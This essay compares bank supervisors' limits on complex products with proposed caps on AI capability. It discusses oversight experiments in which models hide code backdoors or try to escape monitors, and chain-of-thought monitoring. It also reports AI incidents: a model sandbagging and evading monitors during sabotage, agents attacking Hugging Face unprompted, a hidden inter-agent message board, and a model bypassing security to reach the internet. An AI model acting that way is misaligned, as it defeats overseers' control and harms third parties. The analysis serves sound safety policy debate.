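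Limiting how much a bank uses a black-box model can matter more than explaining the model. Suppose the model reduces defaults on C$10 billion of new mortgages from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, and the bank loses a fifth of each loan that defaults. The model saves C$2 million. But if its predictions are wrong in a recession and add 2 percentage points to the default rate, the bank loses an extra C$40 million, 20 times the saving. If the bank used the model for only C$1 billion of loans, the extra loss would be C$4 million.

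OSFI's approach makes most sense where results come quickly. A bank can find out within weeks whether a model is catching card fraud, and can switch it off if it isn't, so perhaps nobody needs to know exactly how it works. But a mortgage model may be used for decades without a housing crash. Its record in good years is weak evidence of how it would perform in a crash, so an explanation of how it works is one of the few ways to find a flaw in advance.

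APRA has asked for more understanding of models but written fewer rules about them. In a letter to the industry on 30 April 2026, it said that institutions should be able to understand how their suppliers' models behave (APRA, 2026). It had examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025, and found that many boards lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management and relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations. Institutions often checked a model only once, although it might later change or get worse. APRA threatened stronger action against institutions that managed the risks badly, but proposed no additional requirements "at this stage".

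By August 2026 the emphasis had moved from understanding the risks to surviving them. Mondaq's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* quotes a joint paper in which APRA and the securities commission told boards that the question was now whether they could make decisions and recover when incidents moved quickly. This is reasonable, since attackers will use the technology even if a bank doesn't, but preparing to recover is a different strategy from keeping the bank's own systems simple.

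In Torys' *Q&A With OSFI Superintendent Peter Routledge* (2026), Routledge says OSFI had so far left banks alone on new technology because they would "figure it out before we will". He now thinks OSFI has to ask whether the industry needs minimum safety standards, and expects it to spend the next few years improving its staff's ability to understand the technology. OSFI had similarly trusted banks to understand structured credit before the 2008 crisis, but CIBC misjudged it and needed its capital to absorb the loss.

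### When the strategy can work

A supervisor who tries to keep banks within its understanding can fail in several ways, and each of them suggests a condition for success.

1. Overseers can recognise what they do not understand. Otherwise they will approve a dangerous product in good faith and then stop worrying about it. One check is to have several teams value the same product without consulting one another. If one team says $95 and another says $60, nobody should claim to understand it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the teams may have made the same mistake.

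2. The boundary holds. A limit on banks achieves little if other firms can do the same business with money that savers may withdraw at any moment. A supervisor therefore needs some authority over those firms, or at least a strict limit on how much banks can lend to them or promise them. It also has to count informal promises, like the Canadian banks' support for their own commercial paper trusts.

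3. Business inside the boundary pays. Banks with safe profits to protect have less reason to look for a way around the rules. OSFI has recently moved towards more competition. In November 2026 it proposed lower capital requirements for small and medium-sized banks' lending, according to Legal 500's *Federal Financial Services Regulatory Updates* (2026). Borrowers may benefit, but if margins on plain loans become very thin, banks will find complicated business more tempting.

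4. Simple risks are still limited in size. Supervisors who understand a property loan perfectly well can still let a bank make too many of them, as happened in Ireland and Spain. Limits on leverage, on lending to one industry and on exposure to interest rates have to accompany any limit on complexity.

5. Rivals do not force the pace. A bank that refuses a profitable product may lose customers, and a country that forbids it may lose banks or growth. At a workshop that OSFI co-hosted in October 2025, several participants thought the greatest long-term risk from artificial intelligence might be failing to innovate quickly enough, according to the Global Risk Institute. Countries could relieve this pressure by adopting the same limits together. But OSFI's decision to postpone the output floor shows how easily one country's delay can become a reason for another's, even after they have agreed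 on a rule.

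## What this suggests about capping AI capability

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), published separate proposals for limiting AI systems that people might be unable to control. Both proposed a kind of capability cap, a rule that developers do not build or use AI systems so capable that people cannot check their behaviour. This resembles limiting banks to business their supervisors understand, so the conditions for success in banking are one way to judge capability caps.

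A cap need not be permanent. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a chosen level of capability. The frontier means the most capable models of the day. A cap that rises as people get better at checking AI is a form of pacing.

### Three kinds of cap

The easiest cap to enforce is a limit on training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate for language models is

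training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so a limit of 10²⁶ would rule it out. Inspectors could estimate the total from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without understanding the model. But the limit becomes looser as methods improve. If a developer learns to get the same results from a third of the operations, it can build a model within the limit that would once have needed three times as much compute.

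A cap can instead depend on what a model can do. Developers test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, and stop training or withhold the model if their safeguards are too weak for its abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes three developers' policies that set conditions for such a halt.

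A developer that tests its models only when compute has grown fourfold might not detect a dangerous ability until well after it appears. According to *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and some other change could conceivably alter a model's risks over a threefold increase or less.

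Officials could also restrict model design by prohibiting models that reason in a form nobody can read. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which lets people or other programs check it for signs of bad intentions.

| Limit on | What an overseer has to check | Main weakness | Closest banking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many chips ran, and for how long | Better methods get more capability from the same compute | Canada's cap on the assets-to-capital multiple |
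| Tested capability | What the model can do when testers push it | Tests may miss an ability, or the model may hide it | Capital requirements based on a bank's own risk model |
| Unreadable designs | Whether people can follow the model's written reasoning | The writing may leave out what matters | Approval of a product before sale |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. His preference is understandable because compute is only a rough guide to danger, but a limit on compute could be a backstop for unreliable capability tests, much as the leverage ratio is for banks' risk models.

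### Measuring what people can oversee

To set a cap at the level people can check, somebody has to find that level. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for companies that use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), borrows a rule from control theory:

*H*(O) ≥ *H*(A),

where *H*(A) measures the variety in the agents' behaviour and *H*(O) the variety the overseers can handle. An agent that chooses among eight equally likely actions has a variety of 3 bits. Ten such agents acting independently have 30 bits, or about a billion combinations. Under the proposal, a company would calculate both sides and refuse to deploy the agents if its overseers fell short.

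This explains why ten agents can be much more than ten times as hard to follow as one. But it is difficult to use as a measurement, because most of the billion combinations may be harmless and nobody can list everything a capable agent might do.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured oversight more directly by having AI models try to catch one another. Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems that people trust to supervise stronger ones that they don't. The researchers called the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini, and had various models play both roles in four games:

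- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion and voting.
- In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who can't see the source material picks the right answer.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a flaw in a working program, and an inspector looks for it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape from a monitor, while another model narrates events and decides who won.

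The researchers gave each model separate Guard and Houdini ratings in each game, using the Elo system from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

The Guard wins half its games when the ratings are equal and one in eleven when it is 400 points behind.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In a simple counting game, skill stayed flat until a model was able enough to play, rose steadily with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the best strategy. The slope of the rising part shows how much extra ability helps each side. In Debate, more able judges did better, but more able debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attackers more, mainly because stronger models more often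 wrote a hidden flaw that worked, though their working flaws were no harder to detect.

Engels and his co-authors also calculated whether a chain of overseers would help, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, and every point of general ability adds one point to each side's rating. Against an opponent 400 points more able, a single Guard wins half the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each check succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four smaller steps, each check succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 per cent of the time. A chain can therefore help, but a longer one is not always better, because each added check can fail.

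The researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more able than its overseer, using the best number of steps for each game. The rates were 51.7 per cent in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames, and they generally fell further as the gap widened. A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in Debate, so that result is less reassuring than it looks.

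These numbers shouldn't be used to set a legal limit, because the researchers told the models to behave deceptively and many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a human programmer. Real oversight could be easier or harder than the games. But the method shows that officials setting a limit would have to choose an acceptable failure rate. By the same formula, a Guard needs an advantage of about 380 rating points to succeed 90 per cent of the time, and about 800 points to succeed 99 per cent of the time. Even 99 per cent is far below the standards of some other dangerous industries. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires nuclear reactors to have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year.

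### Reading a model's reasoning

Overseers have an advantage if they can read what a model is planning. A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, might show, for example, that it plans to alter a test so that its faulty program passes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chance to monitor this reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote the paper, so competing developers had at least some common ground.

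*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives reasons for both hope and concern. When a task is hard enough, models need to write out intermediate steps, much as a person needs paper for a long multiplication. But changing the training rewards could make this writing less informative. Developers could also adopt latent reasoning, in which the model works through a problem in internal numbers instead of words.

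The paper proposes checking the writing for legibility, meaning whether a reader can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Another language model does the scoring, so the check is easy to repeat and could reveal a decline over time. But even a clear and complete explanation may not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the company's fuller report, which separates ordinary tests from tests in which OpenAI encouraged the model to evade its monitors. In the latter, Astra could deliberately do badly without being detected, and could sometimes evade the monitors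 while carrying out sabotage.

Astra also had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 60.9 per cent on OpenAI's measure of this ability, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol, according to Forkast. A model with more of this control can more easily keep a plan out of its written reasoning.

OpenAI also had reassuring results. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra usually behaved better. But if the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop in flags could have come from misbehaviour becoming harder to see.

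It is unclear how much Astra's design contributed. Forkast links the less readable reasoning to a technique that passes information repeatedly through the same parts of the model. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they worried less about the technique's effect on Astra than that other companies might follow and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

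Such a standard would require developers to give up some designs even if they performed better. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that anyone who relies on monitoring needs either the most advanced models to keep their reasoning readable or a reliable way to translate it. Developers would also have to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning.

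### What developers did in 2026

Developers' promises to pause development changed considerably during the year. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The risks became less hypothetical in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months of training, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety.

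Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down, this incident and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic committed to this whether or not its rivals did. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek wider international agreement.

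OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September, after one got around security controls and accessed the internet without authorisation, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

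In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Diario TI reports that regulators could block training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Amodei gave no values for the capability thresholds and wanted a qualified agency to set them.

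Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted its own waiting period, of only 14 days. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, but they are much weaker than the law Amodei wants for everybody.

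OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which appeared the same day, calls for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. This is close to requiring a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can monitor the model, the area where Astra had got worse.

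OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next word is one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model might score 6. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that developers can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

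Amodei wants a law with public enforcement, while OpenAI's proposal relies on shared standards, with no one named to verify compliance or punish violations. Without an enforcer like OSFI or APRA, an AI standard would depend on the goodwill of competing companies.

### Applying the conditions from banking

Supervisors first have to recognise what they do not understand. OpenAI did this in part with Astra by measuring the decline in readable reasoning and publishing the result, though it still released the model, with more monitoring. The hidden message board is a worse sign, because the company did not know there was anything to investigate. Outside evaluators could help by testing a model independently of its developer, like separate teams valuing the same security. Agreement among AI monitors would be weaker evidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that they face the same risks as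 the agents they watch.

A cap also has to keep AI development from moving outside its boundary, which is difficult with open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind the frontier. If a cap stopped only the leading companies, open-weight developers could reach the same level in roughly four months and then pass it. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead, and a 90-day delay about three quarters. Open-weight developers might slow down too if they had been learning from the leaders' models, but a cap should not depend on that.

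A mistake with an open-weight model is also harder to reverse. Canadian investors could exchange their frozen commercial paper for longer-term notes, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A cap would therefore have to apply before release and cover every developer able to reach the threshold. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which makes sense while they are far behind. But if the exemption depended on a company's size and not its model's abilities, a small company with an efficient method could exceed the cap.

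Companies need to earn enough within the limit. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, so it now has stock-market investors who might object to caution, as Morgan Stanley's shareholders did in 2005. They did not seem to object at first. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced the six-week delay, according to Reuters figures that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. But that early rise is weak evidence of how investors would react if the company lost customers for a year.

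Unlike Canada's banks, AI developers have no protected market, and their customers face competitive pressure too. If one company's AI purchasing agent waits a day for human approval and a rival's agent buys within a minute, the first company has a reason to stop requiring approval. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects competition to remove people from such processes wherever they no longer improve the result.

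Even systems that people can check need limits on their use. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 100,000 tasks. A company that gives it 1,000 tasks a day can expect one such mistake about every three months. If users worldwide give it 10 million tasks a day, it will make about 100 a day. Connected agents can also make a problem worse together, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An AI equivalent of exposure limits would restrict how many copies run together, what they can reach on a network, and how much they can spend or delete without approval.

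Finally, rivals should not be able to force the pace. Anthropic's February policy made its willingness to pause depend on its lead, much as OSFI postponed its output floor because other countries might delay theirs. OpenAI complains that it must make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Outside evaluators could help if every leading company admitted them, because each would have some evidence that the others were keeping their promises. But Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) also notes that other forces are still pushing for faster development.

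On this evidence, AI developers do not fully meet any of the five conditions. They have made the most progress on recognising what they do not understand, and seem furthest from securing the boundary.

### Where the comparison fails

A supervisor could fully understand a mortgage from the loan file and recent local sales, but nobody understands even a modest language model that well. Its developers can list every parameter and may still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that the technology cannot be entirely understood.

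A cap low enough to guarantee that people understand the models it allows would rule out models that millions already use. In practice, a cap would have to rely on checking how models behave, which is closer to how OSFI lets banks use black-box models with extra controls. This can work well for ordinary tasks with quick results, but it protects much less against rare behaviour that might appear only when a model has an unusual opportunity to do harm.

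An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. People have deceived bank examiners with false trades and overvalued loans, but the loans did not change when an examiner opened the file, and an independent valuer could still check the building securing a loan. An AI model may itself mislead the examiner. OpenAI had to instruct Astra to evade its monitors, so the result does not show that Astra would choose to do so, but it does show that a good test score would not be conclusive.

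Canada and Australia could also wait while other countries tried new financial products, then adopt the useful ones and avoid the failures. No country can yet import a version of advanced AI that others have proved safe, because the most capable models are new everywhere. A country could wait a year before using a new model in its hospitals or courts, and might learn a lot from other countries' mistakes. But waiting would not protect it from agents that attack computer networks across borders. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet.

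Banks also had capital to absorb losses from their mistakes, as CIBC did. AI developers can limit some kinds of damage with backups and the ability to shut a system down, but they have no equivalent reserve that could make up for a lasting loss of control.

### The case for a cap

Supporters of a cap can argue that repeated small risks become large. If each new frontier model has a chance *p* of escaping human control permanently, the chance of still being in control after *n* models is

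(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Engels and colleagues use this to define a "control half-life", the time until the chance of keeping control falls to one half. If developers produce a new frontier model every three months, the half-life is about 17 years at a 1 per cent risk of losing control per model, and about 20 months at a 10 per cent risk. Producing a model every six months would double both periods.

Fewer models would help less if each were a larger jump in capability, because overseers would face a wider gap each time. A cap addresses this by limiting the size of each jump as well as its timing. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, and it may be so small that the calculation matters little. Supporters of a cap can reply that this uncertainty is a reason for care, because developers may not be able to correct a loss of control after they discover it.

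The extra time would also be more useful now than a few years ago. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently or deceive people in any significant way. Researchers can now study those problems in working systems, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Some people want a much longer delay. A comment on *The Checklist*, an Alignment Forum post, proposes waiting perhaps at least five years before anyone builds AI far beyond the best human experts.

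OpenAI adds that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that tried to do what people wanted, could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If such a system recommended rebuilding a country's electricity grid and nobody could tell whether the plan was good, the officials who approved it would not really be making the decision.

### The case against

The most practical objection to a cap is that careful companies might stop while others continue, which could leave the most capable systems with less careful developers or authoritarian governments. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable partly for this reason, and he supports controls on chip exports to keep China from catching up during a slowdown. A supporter of caps can answer that this is a reason to make the cap broad and the delay modest, since the leaders can give up some of their lead without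 losing all of it. But they are only about four months ahead of open-weight models, which leaves little room for delay.

Critics from the other side think the current proposals are too weak to matter. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself, even if it also leads them to adopt better safety practices. He does not think better practices justify the racing if they are still inadequate. Anthropic answers that a company at the frontier has more influence over its rivals and over the law. This was easier to believe after OpenAI agreed to publish its perplexity scores and called for shared standards, but neither company has yet accepted a binding limit from outside.

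A cap might also measure the wrong thing. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) objects to treating intelligence as something that comes in amounts. A model might be far better than any person at finding security flaws but worse than a child at some everyday task, so a single limit relative to "human intelligence" could be too strict for one ability and too loose for another. This is a strong objection to a cap based on perplexity alone, but a weaker one to separate thresholds for abilities such as hacking or evading monitors, because officials can act on those without deciding what intelligence is.

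Some engineers would rather improve oversight than hold AI back. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that checking each change should take less effort as agents make more of them, while people keep the final say over important decisions. For example, agents might change a program 10,000 times a day. Automatic tests would check every change, and engineers would review only the 20 that affect what the program is supposed to do. If this works, people can oversee far more AI activity without reading all of it.

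It works best where a test can reliably tell good work from bad. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research by Zhu and colleagues, who found that people have the most trouble keeping up when they oversee tasks that are easy to perform but hard to verify. It is easy to check whether a program has sorted a list correctly, for example, but advice on a merger may take years to prove wrong. A cap could let AI do more on its own where people can easily check the result, and much less where they would have to trust it.
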